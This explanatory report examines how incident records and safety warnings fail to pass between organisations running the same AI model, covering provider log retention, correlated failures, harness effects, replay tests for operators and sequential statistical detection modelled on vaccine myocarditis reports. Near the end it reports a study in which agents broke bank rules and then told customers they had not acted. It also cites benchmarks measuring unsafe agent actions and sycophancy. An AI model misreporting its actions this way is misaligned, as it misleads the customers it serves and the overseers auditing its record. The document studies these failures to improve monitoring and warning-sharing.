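# How safety warnings travel between AI deployments that share a model but keep separate incident records

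## What does it mean to share a model but not incident records?

An AI model is a trained system of numerical weights that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Few organisations can build an advanced model in-house because the work takes large amounts of data, computing power and scarce expertise (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, 2023). Most rent access to another company's model, or download one, and use it with their own instructions, data, tools and users. Each such use is a deployment. A bank's help desk and a hospital's note-taking software can therefore run on the same model at the same time.

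When something goes wrong in one deployment, the organisation there writes an incident record, usually for its own purposes. Other organisations that run the same model don't automatically receive it, so a mistake that has already hurt someone in one place can come as a surprise in the next. They hear of it only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to the model, knows who else uses that model, and has a reason to tell them.

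### Forty operators and one bad answer

In an invented example, a company (the provider) develops a model, M, and 40 organisations (the operators, or "deployers" in EU law) use version 3 of it in their work. Twenty operators send their requests to the provider's own online service. Twelve reach M through an intermediary. Some intermediaries are integrators, which build M into a product and sell it, and others are cloud hosts, which run a copy of M on their own computers and rent out access. The remaining eight operators downloaded M's weights and run them on their own machines. They can do this because M is an open-weight model, meaning its weights are available to download.

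One of the twelve is a pharmacy chain that bought a chat assistant from the integrator. The assistant passes each question to the provider's service. A customer asks whether two medicines are safe together, M understates the danger, and the customer takes both and spends a night in hospital. Five weeks later the customer complains. At that point the invented example has left these records behind:

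| Who | What they hold | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy chain (operator) | A complaint log with the customer's account, the hospital stay and perhaps the chat | The instructions the integrator added to the assistant, and whether any other operator has had a similar complaint |
| The integrator | A support ticket from the pharmacy chain, and its own product's traffic | How M was trained and tested, and anything that happens to operators who are not its customers |
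| The provider | A usage log of the question and answer, under the integrator's account, if the log still exists | That anyone came to harm |
| The other 39 operators | Nothing | The event itself |

The provider's log is the least reliable of these. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or needed to prevent harm, and some customers can arrange to have their content excluded. According to its *API and data retention*, Anthropic does not keep conversation content by default, except for its newest top models, for which it requires 30 days' retention. If M's provider followed either policy, the exchange would probably be gone by the time the complaint arrived in week five.

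Even a log that survives may not help. OpenAI keeps its logs to enforce its usage policies and limit harmful use of its models, so it checks them for misuse by customers. A polite question about two medicines breaks no policy, so a wrong answer to it would probably not be flagged.

When a model is offered through a cloud service, its provider may have no log at all. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, rents out models from many providers through a service called Bedrock. It copies each provider's software into accounts that the provider cannot enter, so the provider sees neither the logs nor what customers typed. Some providers require human review of traffic as a condition of access to their models. AWS's *Data retention* states that in those cases AWS keeps the content for up to 30 days, reviews it itself, and shares none of it with the provider. Requests to the eight downloaded copies of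 M never leave the operators' machines.

### Incidents, flaws and warnings

The hospital stay in the invented example is an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. If a pharmacist had seen the answer in time and stepped in, the event would have been a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. Both result from a flaw, a condition or behaviour of an AI system that can lead to harm, whether or not it has yet. If the flaw here is M's tendency to understate this one risk, it was present when the provider released version 3, before anybody had asked the question.

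Institutions define "incident" differently. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses it for actual harm and "hazard" for potential danger. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common form for reporting AI flaws, makes "flaw" the broadest category and counts policy violations as incidents even when nobody was harmed. It gives "hazard" and "vulnerability" identical definitions, since safety engineers tend to use the first term and security professionals the second. In a survey of 12 reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found that many accept only certain categories. A system that accepts only incidents will reject reports of flaws that have not yet harmed anyone.

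Near misses are the easiest incidents to lose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven basic choices in the design of any such system, including how far a risk has to materialise before it becomes reportable. It also discusses near-miss reporting in its lessons from nine case studies of safety-critical industries. A pharmacist's timely correction reveals as much about M as the hospital stay does. But the unharmed customer has nothing to complain about, so the case will go unrecorded unless the pharmacy chain asks its staff to note such corrections.

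A warning is a message to other operators describing a known harm or flaw, the versions it affects and what to do. In the invented example, it could be two sentences: "Version 3 of M understates the danger of combining these two medicines. Until further notice, a pharmacist should answer such questions." A vague warning is hard to act on. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the user reached it and the location. Most existing forms collect only the model's name.

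Warnings differ from reports to an authority and from repairs, though people often confuse them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, distinguishes the three. Information sharing, which includes warnings, is continuous, runs in many directions and aims at prevention. Incident reporting goes one way, as formal notice to a government body by a deadline, and serves oversight. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it.

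A report to a regulator, a fix by the provider and a warning to operators can each happen without the others. Suppose the pharmacy chain in the invented example files a report with a regulator, which the law may or may not require. The other 39 operators learn nothing from it unless the regulator passes it on. Or suppose the provider blocks the bad answer on its own service without telling operators. Operators on that service then have a safer product but no reason to search last month's chats for customers who already took the advice. A warning would give them that reason, but it would not change M, and an operator who ignored it would be as exposed as before.

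### Why M carries no memory of the event

A human adviser who gave the same bad answer would probably hear about the hospital stay and remember it. M keeps no such memory, because its weights do not change while people use it. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for software developers, describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's interface works the same way by default, so the customer's software has to resend the whole conversation with every new message. The model seems to remember earlier messages in a chat because the software includes them in each request.

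Some products keep notes from one conversation to the next. Anthropic offers a memory tool that does this, but the customer stores the notes, so they belong to that one deployment. If the pharmacy chain's assistant had such a tool, a note about the two medicines would stay with the pharmacy chain.

By default, training does not carry the event to other deployments either. OpenAI has not trained its models on data from its programming interface since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic promises not to train on the data it retains without the customer's express permission. These rules protect customers, but they also mean that the exchange about the two medicines does not, by itself, shape the next version of M. Opting in might not change this much, because the provider would receive only a question and a plausible-looking answer. The record that the answer put someone in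 hospital would remain in the pharmacy chain's complaint log.

One running copy of M therefore learns nothing from another unless someone changes the weights, the instructions or the filters. Changing the weights means further training, which produces a new version or, if an operator trains its own downloaded copy, a derivative model. Instructions are the standing text that a deployment sends to M with each user's question. Filters are separate programs that check inputs and outputs and block some of them. How many deployments benefit depends on who makes the change. In the invented example, the pharmacy chain could add an instruction that sends every question about combining medicines to its staff, and its own customers would be safer the same afternoon. The other 39 deployments would keep their existing instructions.

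### How far each party can see

If the model does not carry the lesson between deployments, people have to, and none of them can see the whole chain. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an actor cannot see. An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly, and may know whom those parties deal with in turn. Further along the chain, it may have no way of knowing who is involved or where the data goes.

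In the invented example, the pharmacy chain knows the integrator and perhaps knows that the assistant runs on M. The integrator knows the provider and its own customers. The provider knows its 20 direct customers, the integrator and the cloud host, but it may never have heard of the pharmacy chain. Nobody has a list of all 40. The provider may be able to count downloads of M, but the count would not show who runs the copies or what they use them for.

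Parties that know of each other may still not know what the other knows. Cobbe and colleagues point out that providers may not know the settings in which customers use their models, while customers typically have no access to the model and often have little information about its training and testing. The provider handles traffic from many operators but rarely learns what happened to the person who read the answer. An operator has records of outcomes, but only from its own deployment. Combining the two kinds of record would reveal a rare harm sooner than either could alone.

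Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, observes that a company selling an AI system may be unable to identify all the suppliers behind it, and that a supplier may not know its component has ended up in a sensitive use. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling on outside software, make this worse because an agent may connect to a web service only when it needs it, and the service's owner may not know what the service is part of. Schnurr adds that a company that reaches a model through a programming interface typically has no access to the provider's logs, which matters a great deal for incident records.

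Standing instructions are hidden in the same way. *Position is Power* (2025), which studies how these instructions can bias language models, notes that each organisation in the chain can add its own and can see only those. Suppose that in the invented example the integrator had told M to keep its answers short and reassuring. The pharmacy chain, which cannot read that text, cannot tell whether the bad answer came from M or from the integrator's wording. If it came from M, all 39 other operators may need to know, but if it came from the wording, warning the integrator's customers would be enough.

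Sometimes a failure may have no single cause. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) describe an employee who tells a workplace mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and an open-weight model writes a reply to match. Together, these steps turn a passing remark into a formal report. Neumann and Singh also argue that open weights do not solve the visibility problem. Although anyone can inspect the model, the software around it can stay closed, and each party still sees mainly the parts it manages.

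*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of risks is not passed on: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality; a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk; and some risks arise only when the parts are combined in actual use. The first reason is partly a guess about motives, and better contracts might deal with it. They would do much less about the other two, because suppliers can't pass on risks that haven't been noticed.

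All of this rests more on argument than on measurement. Cobbe and colleagues reasoned from how cloud services and their contracts work, and the retention rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS fit their account well. But *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still describes the empirical record of which organisations depend on which as relatively underdeveloped, so nobody can say how far along the chain the typical provider or operator sees. Cobbe and colleagues suggest ways to see further, including "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out and monitoring of how customers use a service. They estimate that these would show a provider one or two steps of the chain. For M, that might be enough to find the pharmacy chain, but it would not find the eight operators with downloaded copies, who may never have dealt with the provider beyond the download.

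## When does a harm in one deployment predict the same harm in others?

Suppose that, in the invented example, news of the hospital stay reaches the other 39 operators. Each then has to decide whether the same harm is likely in its own deployment. A second pharmacy chain with the same assistant has good reason to worry, while a law firm that uses M to sort its email probably doesn't. Most operators fall somewhere in between, and they can't judge their risk just from knowing that they run the same model.

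### Why copies of a model tend to fail alike

A language model's weights determine how it turns an input into probabilities for the next piece of text. Two copies of M that receive the same input therefore produce almost exactly the same probabilities, whether they run on the provider's servers or in a hospital. If version 3's weights make it likely to understate a danger in response to some input, the same input is likely to produce that error in every deployment of version 3. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which units that look separate fail for one shared reason, so having more of them gives no protection.

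The software around the model usually picks the next piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday. What the copies share is a chance of failing on a given input. How often anyone gets hurt depends on two more quantities, which belong to the deployment:

harm per request = (share of requests that trigger the flaw) × (chance of a bad answer to such a request) × (chance that nothing catches the bad answer)

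Suppose that in the invented example one in 10,000 requests to the pharmacy chain concerns the two medicines, M understates the danger in 30% of its answers to those requests, and staff catch half of these errors. That leaves 15 harms per million requests. A bank's help desk using the same version has the same 30% error rate on such requests, but if only one request in ten million concerns the two medicines, it may never see a case.

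Experiments confirm that failures recur on particular inputs. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday assistant tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, with three attempts in each setting. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of single attempts. If its failures had been random across tasks, it would have failed all three attempts about 5% of the time, but it did so about 25% of the time.

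Some inputs cause many different models to fail. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 linked requests. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed on 16% of the chains, and all ten completed another 16%. If the agents had failed independently, the expected number of such chains would be less than one. Each agent ran a different model in the same software, so the result shows that difficulty lies in particular requests, but not what effect a change of setting would have.

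### What differs between deployments

Much of what a model receives, including its standing instructions, comes from the operator or integrator rather than the user. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked instructions, describes them as fixing the assistant's identity, tools, output format, and when it refuses a request or escalates it. Other differences lie in the software and the people around the model. Each can block a known failure or create a new one, as these possibilities for the invented example show:

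| What differs | How it could block the failure | How it could create one |
|---|---|---|
| Version | A later version no longer understates the danger | An update brings in an error that version 3 did not have |
| Instructions | M has to send medicine questions to staff | M has to keep answers short, so it drops the caution |
| Connected data | A drug database supplies the right answer | An outdated leaflet supplies a wrong one |
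| Tools | M can only talk, and a pharmacist fills the order | M can place the order itself |
| Filters | A filter stops answers about combining medicines | A filter deletes the sentence that held the warning |
| Users | Pharmacists ask, and spot the mistake | Patients ask in everyday words that M misreads |

The version row also covers derivative models, since further training can shift a model's behaviour in either direction.

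### What changes when only the setting changes

The choice of model can affect the average rate of safety failures much more than the choice of harness, the software through which a model reads files and takes actions. Koc and colleagues ran their models in five harnesses. In 15.7% of the 53,100 runs, the agent failed at least one safety requirement, such as keeping private information out of an email. The choice of model accounted for 75.5% of the variation in that failure rate, and the choice of harness for 4.7%. These figures describe the overall failure rate, so an operator can't conclude from them alone that a particular harm in one harness will appear in another.

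That conclusion needs caution because the 12 models ranged from very weak to very strong, which inflates the model's share. When Koc and colleagues considered only the five best models, the harness's share for task success rose from 0.4% to 16.5%. They also ran each harness with its default tools, so the results don't reflect operators' own instructions, data and filters. The safety scores are rough, because human annotators confirmed only 10 of the 17 AI-judged safety failures they checked.

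An average is also a poor guide to any one failure. On the restaurant task, GPT-6.1 Sol failed eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness only because it did not name its source files. In the OpenClaw harness, it made that mistake once in nine attempts. The omission was harmless, but an OpenClaw operator who read a Codex incident record would have expected a failure that rarely happened.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two ways of wrapping the model changed the average safety score by less than two points. A third, which splits a question among several copies of the model and merges their replies, lowered it by 7.3 points. Gringras links the drop to the splitting step, which left the answer options out of what most of the copies received.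 On identical sycophancy questions, this wrapper lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) gives the clearest separation between a model's own failures and those of its surroundings. Huyut ran four open-weight models in five harnesses on 156 customer cases each at a simulated bank and scored their actions against the bank's rules. The share of cases handled correctly varied by 11.5 points between the best and worst harness for one model, while the harness made no detectable difference for another. The difference in harness effects between models was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), so this contrast is only suggestive.

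Two results matter more here than the totals:

- Some failures appeared in every harness. Customers could withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, and the agents had to work out from calendar dates whether the period had passed. They handled only 67% to 71% of these cases correctly, whatever the harness. Adding a reviewer, a second copy of the same model that checked each action, left the score at 66.7%, plausibly because the reviewer miscounted the days in the same way.
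- Other failures appeared in one harness only. When the agent had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its instructions, its score on customers in financial difficulty fell from 100% to 84%. It also made mistakes in screening transfers that were almost absent elsewhere.

A report of the date error would have been a good predictor of the same error at any other bank running these models, but a report of the screening error would have been useful only for banks that supply their rules by search. Huyut switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and leaving it on might have fixed the date error. The bank and its customers were also synthetic.

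Instructions alone can have a larger effect than anything in the bank. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 3 Flash caught 52.8% of phishing messages under neutral instructions and 98.5% under security-minded ones. The weights were the same in both cases. A company that read about a missed phishing message at the first deployment would learn little about the second. (These figures leave out false alarms, which security-minded instructions may well increase.)

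A clean record in a basic deployment is weak reassurance for one with more tools, because an agent that can hardly do anything probably has few chances to do damage. In simulated office work, *ClawsBench* (2026) found that giving agents added "skills" increased the share of unsafe actions, and that a further layer of general instructions counteracted the increase. With neither addition, agents in the OpenClaw harness completed at most 8% of ordinary tasks, though agents in the model makers' own harnesses did 4 to 29 percentage points better.

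Deployments with similar overall failure rates may still fail in different ways. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared the same GLM model in two harnesses. In one, its main failure was acting too early, in 66% of cases. In the other, it acted too early in 29% of cases and took no action at all in 37%, so the total was almost the same. A warning about acting too early would be much more useful to an operator of the first harness than to an operator of the second.

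*ProbeAgent* (2026) offers the strongest evidence against assuming that a failure in one deployment will occur in others. It searched for failures of Claude Sonnet 5 in four harnesses and grouped them by type. Four of the six pairs of harnesses had no group in common. However, the search generated new test situations as it ran, so each harness faced somewhat different tasks. One harness also ran out of time on 46% of its runs, compared with 12% to 13% for the others. The result therefore shows that separate searches found different failures, but it doesn't establish that the harnesses actually fail in different ways.

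The model's capability may also matter. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, found that weaker models caused harm in every harness, while for stronger models the same task could lead to harm in one harness but not another. If that holds outside coding, an incident in one deployment will become a less reliable guide to others as models improve, and operators will need to know more about each deployment's setting.

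### When the other deployment runs a different model

Research on shared failures suggests that a warning about M can also matter to operators that run a different model. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three commercial systems on each of eleven datasets of text, images and speech. On one speech dataset, the systems made errors on 22%, 26% and 47% of recordings. If those errors were unrelated, all three systems would fail together on about 2.7% of recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472), but they failed together on 12.9%. Shared failures were more common than chance would predict in all eleven datasets, and some people found that none of the three systems worked for them.

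When one system improved, on average only 10% of its gains came on cases that both of the others got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. An operator that drops M after a harm may therefore see the same harm with its next provider.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models shared wrong answers more often if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were more accurate. One of the closest pairs was two Llama models that gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. One of them was apparently built on the other, which suggests that a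 flaw can survive a good deal of further training.

Different models also tend to make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how independent a set of models is.

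*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that any claim of "too much" agreement between models needs a baseline, since many models will miss a hard question simply because it is hard. Toups and colleagues deliberately chose independence as their baseline because what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another, and they had no trouble labelling the examples that all three systems got wrong. The dispute changes little for an operator, because a warning that every model gets a question about two medicines wrong is useful whether the cause is shared training data or the difficulty of the question.

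These studies provide weaker evidence about one model used in many places, because they gave every system identical inputs, while real deployments differ in most of what their models receive. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation has the same limit. In it, firms ranked applicants with language models and interviewed the top quarter. Even when 20 firms each drew a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, and the share was much higher when all firms used one model. But every firm also used the same job description. Firms that wrote their own would presumably have made less uniform choices, even with a single model.

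Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a single shared algorithm raises the risk of people being excluded everywhere. Their argument is about whether one algorithm is worse for people than many. Even if they are right, a wrong answer from the shared model can still recur wherever the same question comes up.

### Following one failure through a chain

The failures discussed so far came fairly clearly from either the model or its setting. Neumann and Singh's example of a workplace chatbot, in which an employee's passing remark leads to a formal report, shows how the cause can lie between the two. The example is an illustration, not a documented case, but it is useful for working out who else is at risk.

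The open-weight model comes last in that chain. It receives the case after the company database has added context and the outside service has classified it as a crisis, so things have gone wrong before the model produces any output.

This failure cannot happen at an employer that uses the same model with no crisis service. A second employer that uses the same service and a similar database with a different model is exposed to nearly the whole chain. A warning addressed to users of the model would alarm the first employer but not reach the second. The risk is harder to judge for an employer that uses the service but has no database, because the service might have classified the bare remark correctly.

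Neumann and Singh argue that the problem in the third case is a general one. They say components can add information, change how the model processes text, bring in details about the individual user, remove material or alter the presentation, and that these effects build on one another. Some behaviours appear only when components are combined, so an audit that examines each component separately will miss them. For the same reason, an incident record that attributes a harm to one component may be wrong.

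### A test an operator could apply

The experiments suggest which facts an operator should ask for about an incident in another deployment. The questions below are a proposal, because none of the experiments tested them on real incident reports.

1. **Does the model fail without its surroundings?** Somebody should send the original input to the same version with no added instructions, data or tools. If the failure persists, it concerns everyone whose users might send such an input. If it disappears, the next step is to put the parts back until it returns, and then ask who else uses that combination.
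2. **Is it the same version, in the same mode?** Longpre and colleagues point out that the name Claude covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. A different version is a reason to test, because Kim and colleagues' results show that related models often share errors.
3. **Could our users trigger it?** This covers ordinary requests and anything that connected data might feed to the model.
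4. **Could it do the same damage here?** A wrong answer in a chat window and a wrong order placed by an agent are different harms, even if the model made the same mistake.
5. **Would something here catch it, and would that check fail for the same reason?** A pharmacist is a separate check. A second copy of M may not be, as the reviewer in Huyut's bank showed.
6. **Does it happen when we try it?** The operator should run the input through its own deployment, with its own instructions and tools, many times.

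The last question can overrule favourable answers to the others, because a failure on replay shows that the incident applies. A clean replay is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. If the flaw appears in 30% of answers, a single replay will miss it 70% of the time, and ten replays will all miss it about 3% of the time. If it appears in 1% of answers, 20 replays will all miss it 82% of the time, yet a busy deployment would still produce it regularly.

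The operator should also check what the system did, not just what it wrote. In 26% of the rule violations in Huyut's bank, the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not. Anyone searching past chats for the same failure would have counted those cases as correct refusals.

In the invented example, the test separates operators that look alike from outside. An insurer's health line runs version 3, and a replay without added instructions reproduces the bad answer. The insurer's own instructions send medicine questions to a nurse, so its exposure depends on whether M always follows them, which the insurer can test. A second pharmacy chain has moved to version 4 and gets 20 good answers in a row. It can relax a little, but it should keep a pharmacist on such questions. A clinic uses a downloaded copy of version 3 to write up consultations. Nobody there asks M about medicines directly,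 but the doctors dictate lists of them, and M adds a safety note to each summary. The pharmacy's incident gives the clinic a reason to check those notes.

All three need to know which model version, question and instructions produced the original answer. If the report gives only the model's name, as most existing forms would, they cannot start the replay.

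## How much sooner would pooled records reveal a rare harm?

An operator will replay an incident only if somebody suspects the model. One hospital stay rarely raises that suspicion, because people fall ill for many reasons. Three similar complaints would suggest a pattern, but if the harm is rare, one operator may wait a very long time for the second and third. Pooled records, which combine incidents from several organisations, shorten that wait.

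### Waiting for the third case

Suppose that in the invented example M causes a certain harm once in every 50,000 conversations, and that each of the 40 operators has 10,000 conversations a month. Each operator can then expect 10,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.2 cases a month, or one every five months. Together, the 40 operators have 400,000 conversations a month and can expect 8 cases. Rates would differ between real deployments, but a single rate keeps the arithmetic simple for now.

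These figures are averages, and no operator ever has 0.2 of a case. To find the chance of a particular number of cases, statisticians use the Poisson formula. It applies when an event has many opportunities to happen, each with the same small chance and each independent of the others:

P(k cases) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

Here μ is the expected number of cases, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). For an operator with μ = 0.2, the chance of no cases is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. The chance that one conversation produces no case is 49,999 in 50,000, and raising that to the power of 10,000, for 10,000 conversations, also gives about 82%.

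In any month, an operator has an 82% chance of no case, a 16% chance of one, a 1.6% chance of two and about a 0.1% chance of three or more, so it can learn almost nothing from a month without a case. Even over a year, in which it should expect 2.4 cases, it has a 9% chance of seeing none. The 40 operators together have a 98.6% chance of at least three cases in a single month.

If the third case raises an alarm, the average wait is three divided by the number of cases expected per month. That is 15 months for one operator and 11 days for the full pool.

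| Operators in the pool (invented example) | Expected cases per month | Average wait for three cases | The same wait if only one case in ten gets reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 15 months | 12.5 years |
| 5 | 1 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 20 | 4 | 23 days | 7.5 months |
| 40 | 8 | 11 days | 3.75 months |

The comparison with 15 months overstates the benefit of pooling, because one of the 40 separate operators will probably reach three cases much sooner. A given operator has only about a 1.8% chance of having three cases within 2.7 months, but the chance that at least one of the 40 does is about half. The median wait for the first alarm is therefore about 2.7 months even without pooling. By then, though, the 40 operators have had about 21 cases between them, while a pool would have raised the alarm at three. Only one operator knows about the harm at that point, and the other 39 must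 hear about it from that operator or wait for their own third case.

The 11-day estimate also depends on reports arriving immediately. In the invented example, the customer who spent a night in hospital complained five weeks later. If every report took that long, the pool's alarm would come after about six and a half weeks, by which time about 12 people would have been harmed.

Under-reporting delays detection much more. If only one case in ten is reported, 30 people have come to harm before the pool of 40 receives its third report. Even one in ten may be optimistic. For medicines, *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* puts the share of adverse reactions that voluntary reporting misses at about 95%. Nobody knows the figure for AI, but at that rate the pool would take 7.5 months to receive its third report, and 60 people would have come to harm by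 then. Doubling the share of cases reported would halve the wait, as would doubling the number of operators.

A bare count of three has another weakness, which gets worse as the pool grows. Some customers will end up in hospital for unrelated reasons after talking to M. If that happens once in 500,000 conversations, the pool of 40 will reach three cases in 3.75 months even if M has no flaw. Finding the real harm takes just as long when one case in ten gets reported, so the count alone can't distinguish the two. The operators also need to know how many unrelated cases to expect.

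### When the average hides the people at risk

Now suppose that only the eight downloaded copies in the invented example have the flaw, perhaps because their operators converted the weights to run on smaller machines. Those eight have 1.6 cases a month in 80,000 conversations, or one in 50,000. Divided by the whole pool's 400,000 conversations, the rate is one in 250,000, five times lower. The pooled rate would understate the risk for the eight operators and suggest a risk to the other 32 that they don't face.

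The remedy is to record the version and the setting with every case. If the records leave out how each operator runs M, the difference can't be detected from any number of cases. If all 40 operators faced the same risk, each case would have a one-in-five chance of coming from a downloaded copy, and the chance that the first three all did would be 1 in 125. Three such cases would therefore be enough to make the downloaded copies suspect.

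The same thing happened, on a much larger scale, with myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. The United States collects reports of suspected side effects from patients, doctors, manufacturers and anyone else in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US* (Oster, Shay and colleagues, 2022) reports 1,626 verified cases after 354 million doses, or about 4.6 per million. Among boys aged 16 and 17, the rate in the week after a second Pfizer dose was 105.9 per million, compared with an expected 1.3 from the usual rate of the disease. After the first dose it was 7.3. Among men of 65 and over, it was 0.3 even after the second dose. Using only the overall rate would have underestimated the boys' risk after a second dose by a factor of more than 20.

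These rates depend on an exposure count, the number of uses in which a harm could have occurred. Here it was the number of doses given to each age group and sex. A US government table that Science News printed in *The benefits of COVID-19 mRNA vaccines outweigh the risk of rare heart inflammation* shows why this count matters. Among boys aged 12 to 17, officials expected between 0 and 4 cases after second doses and observed 128. Among men aged 65 and over, they observed 11, which was within the expected range of 3 to 35.

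Oster and colleagues suggest that the cases were detected only months after the first vaccinations because the vaccines had not yet been widely available to younger people. A flaw in M could similarly go unnoticed until the kind of customer it affects starts using M.

The rates also helped officials decide what to do. *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) describes how US vaccine advisers weighed them on 23 June 2021. For every million second doses given to males aged 12 to 29, the advisers expected 39 to 47 cases of myocarditis and 560 fewer hospital stays for COVID-19. They kept recommending the vaccines, and regulators added the risk to the fact sheets. The 1,226 reports received by then could not have supported that decision without the number of doses given.

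### A test that runs while reports arrive

Most of that analysis looked back over months of data. An operator of M would rather know as early as possible, but checking after every report makes it more likely that they will mistake a run of bad luck for a pattern, and checking many groups separately increases that risk. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a sequential test that stays valid however often the operator checks. They designed it to find groups of people whom a system harms more than others, but a group can be defined by anything the reports record, including a version or a setting.

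Applied to the invented example, it works like this:

1. **List the groups and their normal shares.** M's operators fall into three groups: those on the provider's own service, those behind an intermediary and those with downloaded copies. The last group accounts for 20% of conversations.
2. **Choose how much over-representation matters.** Dai and colleagues call this factor β. With β = 2, the test looks for evidence that downloaded copies produce more than 40% of the reports.
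3. **Choose a limit on false alarms,** for example a 10% chance of ever flagging any group wrongly.
4. **Update a score for each group after every report.** The score rises when a report comes from that group and falls when it doesn't.
5. **Flag a group when its score crosses a threshold.**

Dai and colleagues prefer a version in which the score works like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the next report will come from a downloaded copy. At the highest stake, a report from a downloaded copy multiplies the money by 1.6 and any other report multiplies it by 0.6. If downloaded copies produce exactly 40% of reports, the game is fair (0.4 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1), and if they produce less, the gambler loses on average. A large gain is therefore evidence that the true share is above 40%. Under Ville's inequality, the chance that a fair or losing game ever multiplies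 the money by 30 is at most 1 in 30. With three groups and a threshold of 30 dollars for each, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the test runs.

If all the reports come from downloaded copies, eight in a row turn one dollar into 43 and flag the group. The real method starts with low stakes and adjusts them as it goes, so it needs slightly more reports. At 1.6 cases a month, all reported, eight reports take five months. This is slower than the simple alarm at three cases because the test has to show where the harm is concentrated and keep false alarms within its guaranteed limit. Adding groups requires surprisingly few extra reports. With 30 groups instead of three, the threshold rises to 300 dollars, which takes 13 reports in a row instead of eight.

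The weak point is that the test measures who reports, while an operator wants to know who comes to harm. Some groups complain more readily than others. Dai and colleagues give two ways to get from one to the other, and each needs an assumption that the reports themselves can't confirm:

- **Relative risk.** Suppose that the number of reports per real harm in a group is at most b times the average. A group flagged at β then has a risk at least β ÷ b times the average. If no group over-reports by more than 25% (b = 1.25), a flag at β = 1.75 means a risk at least 1.4 times the average. In the invented example, if operators of downloaded copies might report twice as readily as the average for all 40, a flag at β = 2 proves nothing, because 2 ÷ 2 = 1.
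- **Actual rate of harm.** Let T be the rate at which harmed members of the group report, and F the rate at which unharmed members report, both as multiples of the average reporting rate. If T is larger than F, the share of the group that came to harm is at least (β − F) ÷ (T − F). With β = 1.5, F = 1 and T = 2, at least half the group came to harm.

The test also requires the groups' normal shares, and its basic form assumes that reports are independent draws from a fixed pattern. A software update could change that pattern overnight, although Dai and colleagues say they can relax the assumption that it is fixed.

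The test was run on VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis, in the order they arrived, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. Every setting flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, on dates from 22 February to 20 April 2021. The betting version with β = 2 flagged them on 23 March, after 61 reports and three months before the US advisers met. Boys aged 12 to 17 were flagged next, between 8 May and 6 June, around the time 12-to-15-year-olds first became eligible for vaccination.

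Three months probably overstates the gain. The European Medicines Agency had already begun its own review in April, according to *Disentangling a Thorny Issue*. Dai and colleagues also knew which disease to search for, though this was less of an unfair advantage than it seems, since Oster and colleagues say US officials had myocarditis on their watch list from the start of the vaccination programme. Operators of M would have no such list, so they might have to run the test on dozens of types of harm, or wait until somebody noticed the right one.

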